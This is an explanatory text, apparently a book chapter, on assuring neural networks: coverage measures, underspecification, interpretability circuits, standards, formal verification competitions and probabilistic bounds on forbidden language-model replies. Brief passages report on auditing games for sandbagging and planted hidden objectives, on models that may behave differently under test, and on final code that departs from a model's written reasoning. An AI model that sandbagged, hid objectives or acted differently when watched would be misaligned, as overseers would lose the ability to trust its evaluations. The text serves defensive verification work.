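Testing a typical image network on a single photograph runs practically every line of its code, because the layers carry out the same multiplications whatever the picture shows. A reviewer therefore learns almost nothing from 100% line coverage, which the network reaches after one test.

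Researchers have tried counting units instead. One simple measure treats a unit as covered if at least one test makes its output positive. Bollig's small network, which returns the larger of two numbers, shows how this can mislead. Suppose training went wrong, so that the first unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) instead of ReLU(x₁ − x₂), while the other two still compute ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The network still adds the first two units' outputs and subtracts the third's.

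| Inputs | Three units | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −5 and −3 | 0, 0, 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 10 and 2 | 14, 2, 0 | 16 | 10 |

The first two tests activate all three units, and the faulty network passes both. A tester who stopped at full coverage would never see the third row. Covering every combination of active and inactive units is stricter but soon becomes impossible, since 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Unit coverage may still help testers find unusual inputs. But a unit that never activates doesn't lead the reviewer to a forgotten requirement, because no requirement called for that unit.

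A high test score also does not establish how a model will behave under conditions the test did not cover. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kinds of model several times, changing little more than the random seed. The models had nearly equal scores on ordinary test data but behaved differently under other conditions. For example, models that read photographs of the retina differed in how well they handled pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this "underspecification" because the data and the test score do not determine which of many possible models the training will produce.

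One training run might produce a pedestrian detector that relies on the shape of the legs, while another might produce one that relies on the shadow the simulator draws under every figure. Both could find 95% of the pedestrians in the simulated test images, but the second would fail on an overcast day.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) trained a tiny language model, with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, to choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. A mathematical check confirmed that small disturbances to the model's internal values would not change its choices. Somani then retrained the model with the same intended architecture. Tests found no wrong choices by the new version, but the check could not reach a verdict on half of the inputs for either task.

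Evidence about one training run therefore may not apply to the next. The reviewer has to examine the exact weights that will go into the car, and can also ask the engineers to train several versions and report how much they differ under difficult conditions.

### Reading the design out of the weights

Interpretability researchers use several tools to try to figure out how a trained network works. If they succeeded completely, the reviewer would have the design document that the network otherwise lacks.

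A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal values. To test the pedestrian detector, researchers could record the values in one layer for a thousand images, half of them taken in rain, and train a probe to identify which images show rain. If the probe succeeds on new images, that layer contains information about rain. The detector may still not use that information to detect pedestrians.

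Single units are often hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many units. In one common method, they train a second network to express a layer's values as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. They then give each pattern a name, such as "legs", based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. The name is a guess and needs testing.

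A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. Researchers usually find one by switching off components and keeping those that seem to matter. Of the three, a circuit is closest to a piece of the design that fulfils a requirement, which is what the reviewer wants.

Circuits found this way can be fragile. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits in small image networks, including one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. A standard search removed components as long as the remaining circuit agreed with the full network on sample images, within a set tolerance. The agreement held for every slightly altered version of those images in only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset.

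They also built a search that removes a component only if a verifier, a program that checks a property mathematically, can prove that the agreement still holds. The verifier checks whether the full network and the circuit, given the same input, could ever produce outputs that differ by more than the tolerance. All the resulting circuits passed this check, and they were only slightly larger than those from the standard method. But each search took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the standard method, and current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

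A network may have more than one correct circuit for the same behavior. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network that receives two bits and returns the second. It combines six parts with "exclusive or", an operation that gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. One part copies the second bit, so it explains the output by itself. Another copies the first bit, and a third gives the exclusive or of both bits. The last two together also produce the second bit, though neither does alone. Two reviewers could therefore find two correct circuits that share no parts, each with nothing superfluous in it.

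### A circuit that a solver can check

Somani went further with a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The aim was to explain how the model chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, in a form that a solver could check. A solver is a program that searches for a case that breaks a stated condition, or proves that none exists.

Somani first looked for circuits in the unmodified model, both for quotation marks and for a similar task with brackets. The first bracket circuit was right on every prompt used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Another, based on more prompts, got 255 of 256 new ones right. The last got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use), so it explains very little. The last quotation-mark circuit was much smaller but made one mistake in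 512 prompts.

Somani then changed the model to make it easier to check. This meant removing a step that rescales the model's internal values, replacing two attention heads with short written programs, and adjusting only the weights that belong to those programs. One of the two programs turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has just three connections, and the solver took about 67 seconds to confirm four things about it:

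- It makes the same choice as a simple written rule on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.
- Changes to irrelevant parts of a prompt do not affect the choice.
- Each of the three connections is necessary for at least some prompts.
- Small disturbances to the circuit's final internal values do not change the choice.

Somani notes that the proof applies only to the altered model, not the original, and only to those 1,280 prompts. It establishes only which of the two quotation marks scores higher, so the full model could prefer some other token. The solver also found a prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails. There is no such proof for the bracket task at this scale.

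The failed attempts may be more useful to a reviewer than the proof. In one, Somani installed the programs and retrained the whole model, which then behaved correctly, but removing both programs did not change its choices. A reviewer who had read the programs and checked the outputs would have had a convincing but wrong explanation of how the model worked.

The explanation was wrong because the model had a backup. Even before the programs were inserted, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 choices right with the two original attention heads switched off. If engineers disabled a circuit they had found for a harmful behaviour, a similar backup could keep the behaviour going.

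### What inspection can and cannot support

Inspection can reveal the cause of a known failure. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian, and a map of the image areas that influenced its answer highlights only the road sign behind the person. The engineers can cover the sign and run the detector again. If it now finds the pedestrian, they have good evidence that the sign caused the miss. The map can also point to a fault in the data. Kuwajima and colleagues note that if a model focuses on a sensible area and still gets a "wrong" answer, the label may be wrong.

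Inspection can also suggest what to test. If a probe can recover information about the simulator's shadows from the detector's internal values, the detector may rely on those shadows. The probe can't show that it does, but testing the detector on images without shadows may.

An inspection that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Researchers can only look for behaviour they have thought of, with methods that may miss it, and a result for 1,280 prompts doesn't show how the model will respond to another. Auditing games are one way to measure how much researchers miss. One team trains a hidden objective or habit into a model, and another tries to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies this format to sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it could.

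A high success rate in such a game would be encouraging, but would need careful interpretation. If auditors find 80% of planted objectives and never raise a false alarm, and 1 model in 20 has such an objective, then a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has one from 5% to about 1%. This assumes that real objectives are as easy to find as planted ones, and that auditors look as hard when they don't know whether there is anything to find. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of planted behaviour can't be detected by any efficient inspection.

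### Reviewing how the team made the model

A reviewer who can't follow a network's design may still be able to review the engineers' decisions. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that engineers arrive at a network by trial and error, and that the result often makes sense only to someone who knows the changes that led to it. They propose that the team keep every version and link it to the previous one, with a reason for the change and a measurement that shows an improvement.

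An entry for the pedestrian detector might record that version 7 added 600 dusk scenes because half of the misses occurred at dusk, and that the share of missed pedestrians fell from 9% to 6%. The team has to choose a measurement that suits the task. For a braking system, for example, mistaking a pedestrian for a car might count as worse than the reverse. If the team changes the measurement halfway through the project, it has to recheck every version.

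A team could cheat by handing over only the final version of its network and claiming it was the first attempt. Aravantinos and Diehl consider making teams start from an approved simple network and enlarge it in small steps. But some networks show no benefit until they have gained several layers, so the rule would block useful designs. An honest record of earlier versions could also reveal a supplier's trade secrets to the car manufacturer.

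The record also helps the reviewer check whether repeated trial and error has spoiled the test data. If the team tests 50 versions on the same images and keeps the one that scores best, that score may be partly due to luck. Adelard warns against tuning a model to its tests in this way. The reviewer should therefore find out who had access to the final test data, and when.

Kuwajima and colleagues want engineers to record enough for someone else to repeat the training, including the data, the model's structure, its initial weights, the learning rate and the random seed. A reviewer with enough computing power could then retrain the network and check whether the weights match. Matching weights would confirm that the records are complete, but retraining would also reproduce any mistakes in the data.

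The handwritten code around the network can still go through an ordinary review. Adelard notes, for example, that automatic analysis can prove the code will not crash from certain kinds of error. This matters because even a perfect detector is useless if the program running it stops.

Adelard doubts that a good development process is as strong evidence for a trained model as it is for hand-written software. The UK nuclear industry justifies a computer-based system with evidence of excellent development and with independent checks. In conventional development, each stage should find faults left by the previous one. A training run has no such sequence of readable stages, and independent checks of the finished model often only test it from the outside. A careful development record therefore can't show that the model works, though a careless one is a good reason to reject it.

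### What aviation and automotive standards require

Aviation regulators use the term "learning assurance" for evidence that a team has found and corrected errors in its data and training. Most of the relevant European documents are still drafts or proposals, while the car industry has a published specification.

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Machine learning that assists or works with people in aviation | Published in March 2024 |
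| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds further AI techniques and more advanced automation | Published for comment in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development and assurance of aviation systems that use machine learning | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
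| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety and AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that engineers may not be able to describe a trained model's behaviour fully by breaking down its requirements. It expects them to define the system's operating conditions and explain how they selected, labelled and protected the data. They must also show that the data represent those conditions, test the model's robustness, and control changes to it. The effort required depends on the risk. A tool may not need formal approval if someone independently checks everything it produces.

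EASA's draft concept paper, on which the agency invited comments, extends this guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and to operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). The detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07 are EASA's response to the EU's AI Act. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

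ED-324/ARP6983 deals most directly with the reviewer's problem. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on this draft standard since 2019. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the same gap that Aravantinos and Diehl found: the design that the machine develops does not trace directly to what the system needs to do. The draft groups the model and the data processing it needs into a "machine learning constituent", which engineers assess as a single unit. Conventional standards still apply to the rest of the system.

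*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the planned process as W-shaped. Engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there. The second half is closer to ordinary software work because the programmers have an exact target to reproduce, the finished weights.

The first edition will be narrow in scope. The August 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, and it excluded the two most critical levels of aviation software, where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. An earlier ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The committee missed its target of publishing in June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the end of December. Supporting material on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

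Other aviation bodies recommend limits on where engineers use these models. MAA (2025), a notice from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, recommends that early applications use models that remain fixed and operate within defined conditions. NASA recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the responsible authority has approved a documented safety case and measures to control the risks.

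For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements for AI components, dataset management, testing, and monitoring after release. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adds to older standards such as ISO 26262, which deals with failures in a vehicle's electronics and software. Version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, which car makers use to assess their suppliers' development processes, includes a process for managing machine-learning data. intacs' *DM SPICE EU Acts* (2026) describes that process as much shorter and less detailed than its counterpart in DM SPICE, a separate model for data management.

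None of these documents was written for a city that buys a language model, though the Australian government's AI standard comes closer. The standard, from the Digital Transformation Agency, requires public bodies to identify why they use particular data, but only recommends that they trace where the data came from. In the United States, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers draft templates that suppliers could use to describe their models and datasets.

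The city could ask its supplier to fill in such a template, though it would probably still not see the training data. It has full control over the instructions and benefit rules it adds itself. It can label each sentence of that text with the regulation it is based on, so that when a regulation changes, a benefit officer can find the sentences to update.

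## Proving properties of a trained network

Even a careful development record and good test results don't show what a network does with inputs that nobody tried. For some networks, engineers can answer that with a proof. They give a verifier the network f, a set X of inputs, and a condition that the outputs should meet. The verifier tries to prove that f(x) meets the condition for every x in X, or to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. If it runs out of time first, the result is "unknown".

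### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and this output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The engineers want to prove that y is never more than 1.5. They could try a million pairs of inputs without finding a violation, and infinitely many pairs would still be untested.

The simplest method of proof passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the property.

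No pair of inputs actually gives 2, because x₁ would have to be both 1 larger and 1 smaller than x₂. The calculation lost the connection between the two units when it replaced each with a range.

Splitting the problem into cases restores the connection. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit gives 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit gives 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every pair of inputs falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 0.9, the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would have been a counterexample.

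Verifiers automate this procedure, which computer scientists call branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds on the output over all of X. If the bounds don't settle the question, it picks a unit that could be active or inactive, splits the problem into those two cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each, splitting again where necessary.

Better bounds mean fewer splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends. Using that line for both units gives

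y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

and proves the property without any splitting. The inputs are still in the formula, so they cancel out. The leading verifiers work with straight lines like these, a technique known as linear bound propagation. In a deep network each line leaves a little slack, the slack accumulates from layer to layer, and the verifier often has to split anyway.

### Why the work can double with every unit

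Ten undecided units can produce 1,024 cases, and each additional unit can double the number. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this growth as the main limit on solvers and recommends delaying the splits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues had done this in *Reluplex* (2017), a solver that treats each ReLU as a single constraint and splits it into cases only when necessary. It could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods.

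Katz and colleagues also proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. To prove this, they encoded a logic puzzle as a network. Let a, b and c each be 1 for true or 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) is 0 if c is true while a and b are both false, and 1 otherwise, so a single unit can test the statement "a or b or not c". A layer of such units can test a long list of statements at once. A fast way to check whether any input makes every statement true would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

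This result is about the worst case. In real networks many units stay active, or stay inactive, throughout X and never need splitting.

Counterexamples are also much easier to check than proofs. An engineer who doubts a counterexample can run the network on it once. A proof that none exists may go through many thousands of cases, and the engineer usually has to trust the program that produced the proof.

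### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, which are unusually good candidates for proof. Each of the 45 networks has only five inputs and 300 units in six layers. Each network scores five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is selected.

The researchers wrote ten properties. One is roughly that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. To state this formally, they gave a range for each of the five inputs, which together make up X, and used a comparison between the scores as the condition.

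Researchers still use these properties to compare verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the benchmark. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per problem.

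A proof of the property above covers every head-on encounter in the chosen ranges, including ones that simulations would miss. It doesn't cover an aircraft approaching from the side. Ten properties leave most of the network's behaviour unspecified, so a network could satisfy all of them and still often disagree with the certified table.

The proof also assumes the five inputs are correct. If the aircraft's sensors can be wrong by 50 metres, the engineers should widen the ranges by that much before they start, though the property may then turn out to be false.

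### The 2026 competition

The organisers of the annual competition run every tool themselves, on rented computers of similar cost. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each with its own network, property and time limit. The table gives results for the four tools that solved the most problems and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
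|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

The winner settled 94% of the problems. Second place went to Vibecheck, a newcomer that two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

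SuperSimple searches quickly for a counterexample, then calculates bounds without splitting the problem into subproblems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. An engineer with little time can therefore still look for failures, and should do so before attempting a proof.

The same tools could have scored much higher or lower than 94% on a different selection of problems, so the figure does not estimate how many real requirements engineers could prove. Researchers choose the problems, often to make them hard or to make them finish within the time limit, and the competing teams vote on which sets go into the main track. For one set, the organisers' colleague Konstantin Kaulen deliberately drew 30% of the problems from those that had earlier timed out, which made up only 5% of the original pool. The developers of another set removed every problem that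 a simple method could solve or refute. Almost a third of all the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

### How large a network can be

The size of X matters as much as the size of the network. The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, but there were only 18 problems for it, and the easiest allow just one pixel to change. Another set of problems concerns whether a classifier for indoor robots gives the same answer when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre.

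Certified accuracy gives a better idea of what proof can do for an image classifier. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose classification a verifier can prove stays the same under every small change. Kaulen measured it for six networks. One of them sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories and gets 83.54% right. Its certified accuracy is 66.04% when each colour value may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people would hardly notice. At most 6.58 points of the difference come from images on which the verifier ran out of time. For the other images that make up the difference, some change within that limit alters the answer.

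Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds. A wider version of the same CIFAR-10 network was slightly more accurate but timed out more than twice as often, and its certified accuracy fell to 60.28%. These networks had been specially trained to make proof easier. Networks trained for accuracy alone often classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so engineers accept more misclassified images in exchange for networks that are easier to verify.

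Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The contest's main set of transformers contains two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers each, and their designers simplified the architecture to make proof feasible. The difficulty comes from attention, which gives every token a weight and makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose two tokens each have a score between 0 and 1. Either weight can then be anything from 0.27 to 0.73. A verifier that bounds each weight separately has to allow for both being 0.73, even though the two always add up to 1.

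*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) presents a fast way to calculate the exact worst case for a layer's weights, given the ranges of the scores. On a small transformer that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of images with a proof from 20.3% to 77.8%. On a similar network that distinguishes all ten digits, under the same disturbance, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Even recognising ten digits is a much simpler task than the housing-benefit assistant's.

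### Exact arithmetic and the program that actually runs

Most verifiers treat the network as if it used exact arithmetic, but computers round. With the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on two machines. If a proof leaves only a tiny margin, the deployed program may still violate the property.

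The competition has changed its rules to deal with this. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. This changed the problem, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within X, and the organisers run it through a fixed reference version of the software. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds. PyRAT can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

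Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT had 94 results in the "incorrect or missing" category, and Agate, a new and unfinished tool, had 955, partly because of a late error in the code that writes out its counterexamples. A false proof is usually caught only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so an error that all the tools share could go unnoticed. To look for such errors, researchers contributed 100 logic puzzles with known answers and a set of networks with hard-to-find counterexamples. The organisers eventually want every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them. Until then, an engineer with a safety-critical property should run at least two verifiers that don't share code.

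Even a correct proof about the network may not apply to the whole program. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out that software often transforms an input before the network receives it, and that this step is usually missing from the specification. Suppose engineers prove that a pedestrian detector tolerates a change of 0.01 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the car's software rescales dark images to increase their contrast, a change of 0.005 in the camera picture could become 0.02 at the network's input. The proof would then cover only much smaller changes to the camera picture than the engineers think. They can fix this by including the rescaling in the function they verify.

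### What a formula can express

Faster verifiers won't solve the pedestrian detector's more basic problem. It must find pedestrians, but nobody can write a formula for the set of images that contain one. Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats.

Researchers therefore mostly prove local robustness. They take one image x and a small distance ε, and prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within ε of x. Alberti and colleagues say this property is popular because it makes sense for any image or text, while a specification of what the network should do is often impossible to write.

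Local robustness is a weak substitute. A detector that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust. If a detector misses the person in x, a proof of robustness only confirms that it will miss them in all the neighbouring images. A picture of the same person with an umbrella is far outside the permitted distance, so the proof doesn't cover the kind of variation a driver would worry about. The competition's object-detection problems are closer to what driving requires, since they test whether at least one box around the object remains under every small disturbance, but they use a much reduced network and images of 52 by 52 pixels.

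Some of the trouble came from the language engineers use to write properties for verifiers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in the first version of the standard. The first version had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output. It gave users no way to state which kind of numbers they meant, and it didn't precisely define the mathematical problem a file represents.

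The new version deals with all four. Roy and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical reasoning, to make sure that the definitions are consistent. Engineers can now write properties about several networks, or about one network used several times. Previously they had to merge the networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. For example, they could ask whether a compressed ACAS Xu network ever scores an advisory very differently from the original, or whether a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part ever predicts a longer life for a more worn part. The second question requires comparing one network's outputs for two inputs.

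Version 2.0 caught on quickly, and every set of problems in the contest's main track was available in it. It lets engineers specify 32-bit numbers instead of exact ones, but the verifier still has to do the arithmetic accordingly. Version 2.0 also relies on ONNX, the usual file format for the networks themselves, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group has been working on one since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

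### Bounding the probability of a forbidden reply

Engineers might want to prove that no message of up to 100 tokens can make a language model produce a forbidden reply. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, explain that this fails if the verifier can only run the model and look at its output, because in the worst case it has to try every message. They suggest approximating the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler kind of machine for which computer scientists already have verification methods. But their method applies to a transformer with a single layer, and building the automaton requires running the model on every string up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion strings of length two.

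Other researchers fix the message and study the possible replies. This is easier because a language model assigns a probability to every next token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A verifier can extend the most likely partial replies first and check each finished reply against a rule.

Suppose the verifier has done this for a while with one question to the housing-benefit assistant. Acceptable replies make up 70% of the total probability so far, and forbidden ones 5%. The remaining 25% belongs to replies it hasn't finished exploring. The true probability of an acceptable reply is at least 70%, if all the remaining replies are forbidden, and at most 95%, if they are all acceptable. After more work the figures might be 85%, 7% and 8%, which narrows the range to 85–93%. The engineers can stop at any time and still have a correct range.

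Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, built a verifier on this principle and proved that always extending the most likely unfinished reply is the most efficient order. The verifier needs the model's exact next-token probabilities, so the model's developer and anyone with an open-weight model can use it, but a customer who receives only text can't. The rule must give the same result every time it is applied to the same reply. The verifier's findings apply only to replies up to a fixed length, and only if the software picks tokens with exactly the probabilities the model assigns (temperature 1).

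The researchers tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts were difficult mainly because they combined ordinary test requests with instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. The researchers called a prompt "safe" if the probability of an acceptable reply was at least 90%, and "risky" otherwise.

For toxic language, the method proved that 279 of the prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one was safe, leaving 20 undecided. For Qwen3-4B, it proved that 54 were risky and 142 were safe, leaving 104 undecided. For insecure code, between 120 and 161 prompts were undecided, depending on the model. Each prompt took about two minutes. On the toxicity task, the method identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that drew replies at random.

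Proofs can also show whether a model's final answer follows from the reasoning it writes first. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where the draft code in a model's reasoning passed their security check. They could prove that the final code was risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, which a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

These results are impressive for models of this size, but they are far from what the city needs. A "safe" prompt could still lead to a forbidden reply one time in ten, while the city's limit is 1 in 1,000. To prove that a prompt meets that limit, the verifier could leave at most 0.1% of the probability unresolved, but it left an average of 22% unresolved for Qwen3-4B's toxicity prompts. The replies were also at most 32 tokens long, about one sentence, and the number of possible replies grows rapidly with length. Another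 trained model classified the replies as toxic or not, so a proof is only as good as that model's classifications. For wrong statements about eligibility, the city has no automatic rule, only two benefit officers.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search only for harmful replies. They identify a pattern in the model's internal values that is associated with harmful text, then first explore the replies that match it. A misleading pattern would only make the search less efficient. Each harmful reply they find has a known probability, and the model's overall chance of giving a harmful reply is at least the sum of these probabilities. The method can therefore prove that a model is unsafe, but it can't prove that a model is safe.

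With a small budget, Nazeri and colleagues usually found a minimum probability of harmful replies above zero where random sampling had found no such replies. But most of these minimums were far below one in a million, and some were so small that nobody would ever see a harmful reply in practice. Language models give nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so a minimum above zero means little until somebody compares it with the number of times people will ask. The harmful replies may be more useful, because developers can train the model against them.

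### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024 researchers including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a much more ambitious use of proof, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the idea.

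The argument for it is that if a failure would be catastrophic, a record of successful tests isn't enough, especially for a capable system that might behave differently when it is under test. The network could propose a plan, and a much simpler program could check a proof that the plan is safe, so nobody would have to prove things about a huge network. AI can also do more and more of the verification work, as Vibecheck's second place illustrates.

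Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods can't give provable guarantees for safety-critical learned systems. Real environments are open and keep changing, specifications are often missing, and verifiers can't handle large networks. Engineers can reasonably hope that a small conventional program has no faults, but not that a trained model has none, because failures in trained models are so easy to find.

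An alternative to proving a property for every input is a statistical guarantee, which bounds the probability of failure on a random use. This probability weights each wrong answer by how often its input occurs, so a mistake is acceptable if it is rare enough. A statistical guarantee needs far less mathematics than a proof, but it needs a realistic picture of how people will use the system, and it no longer holds when that use changes.

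Part of this criticism is now out of date. In 2023, few people would have expected proofs about the replies of a 70-billion-parameter model, even for single prompts and single sentences. The objection about the environment is stronger, and two of the contest's problem sets illustrate it well. One asks for a proof that a controller keeps a small drone stable, but the drone in the proof is itself a small neural network, trained to imitate how a drone moves. If a gust of wind makes the real drone behave differently, the proof is still valid for the network but not for the real drone. In the other set, the camera images come from a network that generates pictures of the road ahead, so the proof covers only the pictures that network can generate.

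All engineering, including bridge building, relies on simplified models, and this works where the physics is well understood and the model's errors are known. Power grids are a good candidate because engineers can write down the limits on voltage and current, and one set of problems in the contest already involves checking whether a network's proposed settings could break them. For an assistant that talks to people, the model of the world would have to predict what a resident does after reading a reply, and the specification would have to define harm. Nobody has shown how to write either, and a better verifier would not provide them. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks plausible for systems that control well-understood machines, but much less plausible for general-purpose assistants.

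### When proof is the right choice

A proof is worth attempting when the system has few inputs, the property fits in a formula, and a single failure would be serious enough to justify the effort. The ACAS Xu networks meet all three conditions. Engineers can also divide the encounters into regions, use the network where a proof succeeds, and keep the lookup table where the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. They should treat a timeout as a failed proof, since a region may be hard to verify because the network is close to violating the property there.

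A proof could cover a few narrow properties of SMIRK's detector, such as that if it detects a pedestrian in an image, it still does so after any uniform brightness change of up to 5%. The engineers would have to repeat the proof for many images, and the results would add to the evidence from driving tests but not replace any of it.

With a large model, it often makes more sense to prove something about a small guard around it. The sentence classifiers in the contest are an example of how this could work. A language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide whether, for example, the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated many rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifiers had to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.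 The city could use such a guard to make sure that its assistant answers this question honestly. But the proof doesn't cover how the language model produces the 30 numbers, and a resident's wording may fall outside the box.

A hand-written guard is better still when it is sufficient. If the city lets its assistant submit application forms, a short program can block any form whose income figure differs from the one the resident confirmed on screen. Engineers can prove that this program works whatever the language model produces, provided that the assistant cannot submit forms any other way.

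## Choosing evaluation methods for the system and its use

A short program can make sure that no application form goes out with an unconfirmed income figure. The city also wants to know whether its assistant gives residents the right answers, but nobody can prove that it does. NIST accepts in its 2025 outline that formal verification of large models is generally out of reach, and that evaluations will often reveal likelihoods instead of certainties. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of the field's research traditions, gives as one reason that guarantees require a deep understanding of how a system works, which people often lack for the most advanced systems. Evaluators must then choose among methods that give weaker evidence, and the right choice depends on what they need to find out.

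### Five questions that narrow the choice

An evaluator can get from a system to a short list of methods by answering these questions in order:

1. What decision will the result inform? If the city is choosing between two language models, it needs a comparison. If it is deciding whether to open the assistant to the public, it needs to know whether the assistant meets its thresholds, and the better of two models may still miss them. If the city would launch whatever the result, the evaluation is a waste of money.
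2. What kind of claim does the decision need? The city may need to know that the assistant never does something, that it does so at most a certain share of the time, or that it works better than the service residents have now. With an agent, it may matter whether the model is able to do something or inclined to do it.
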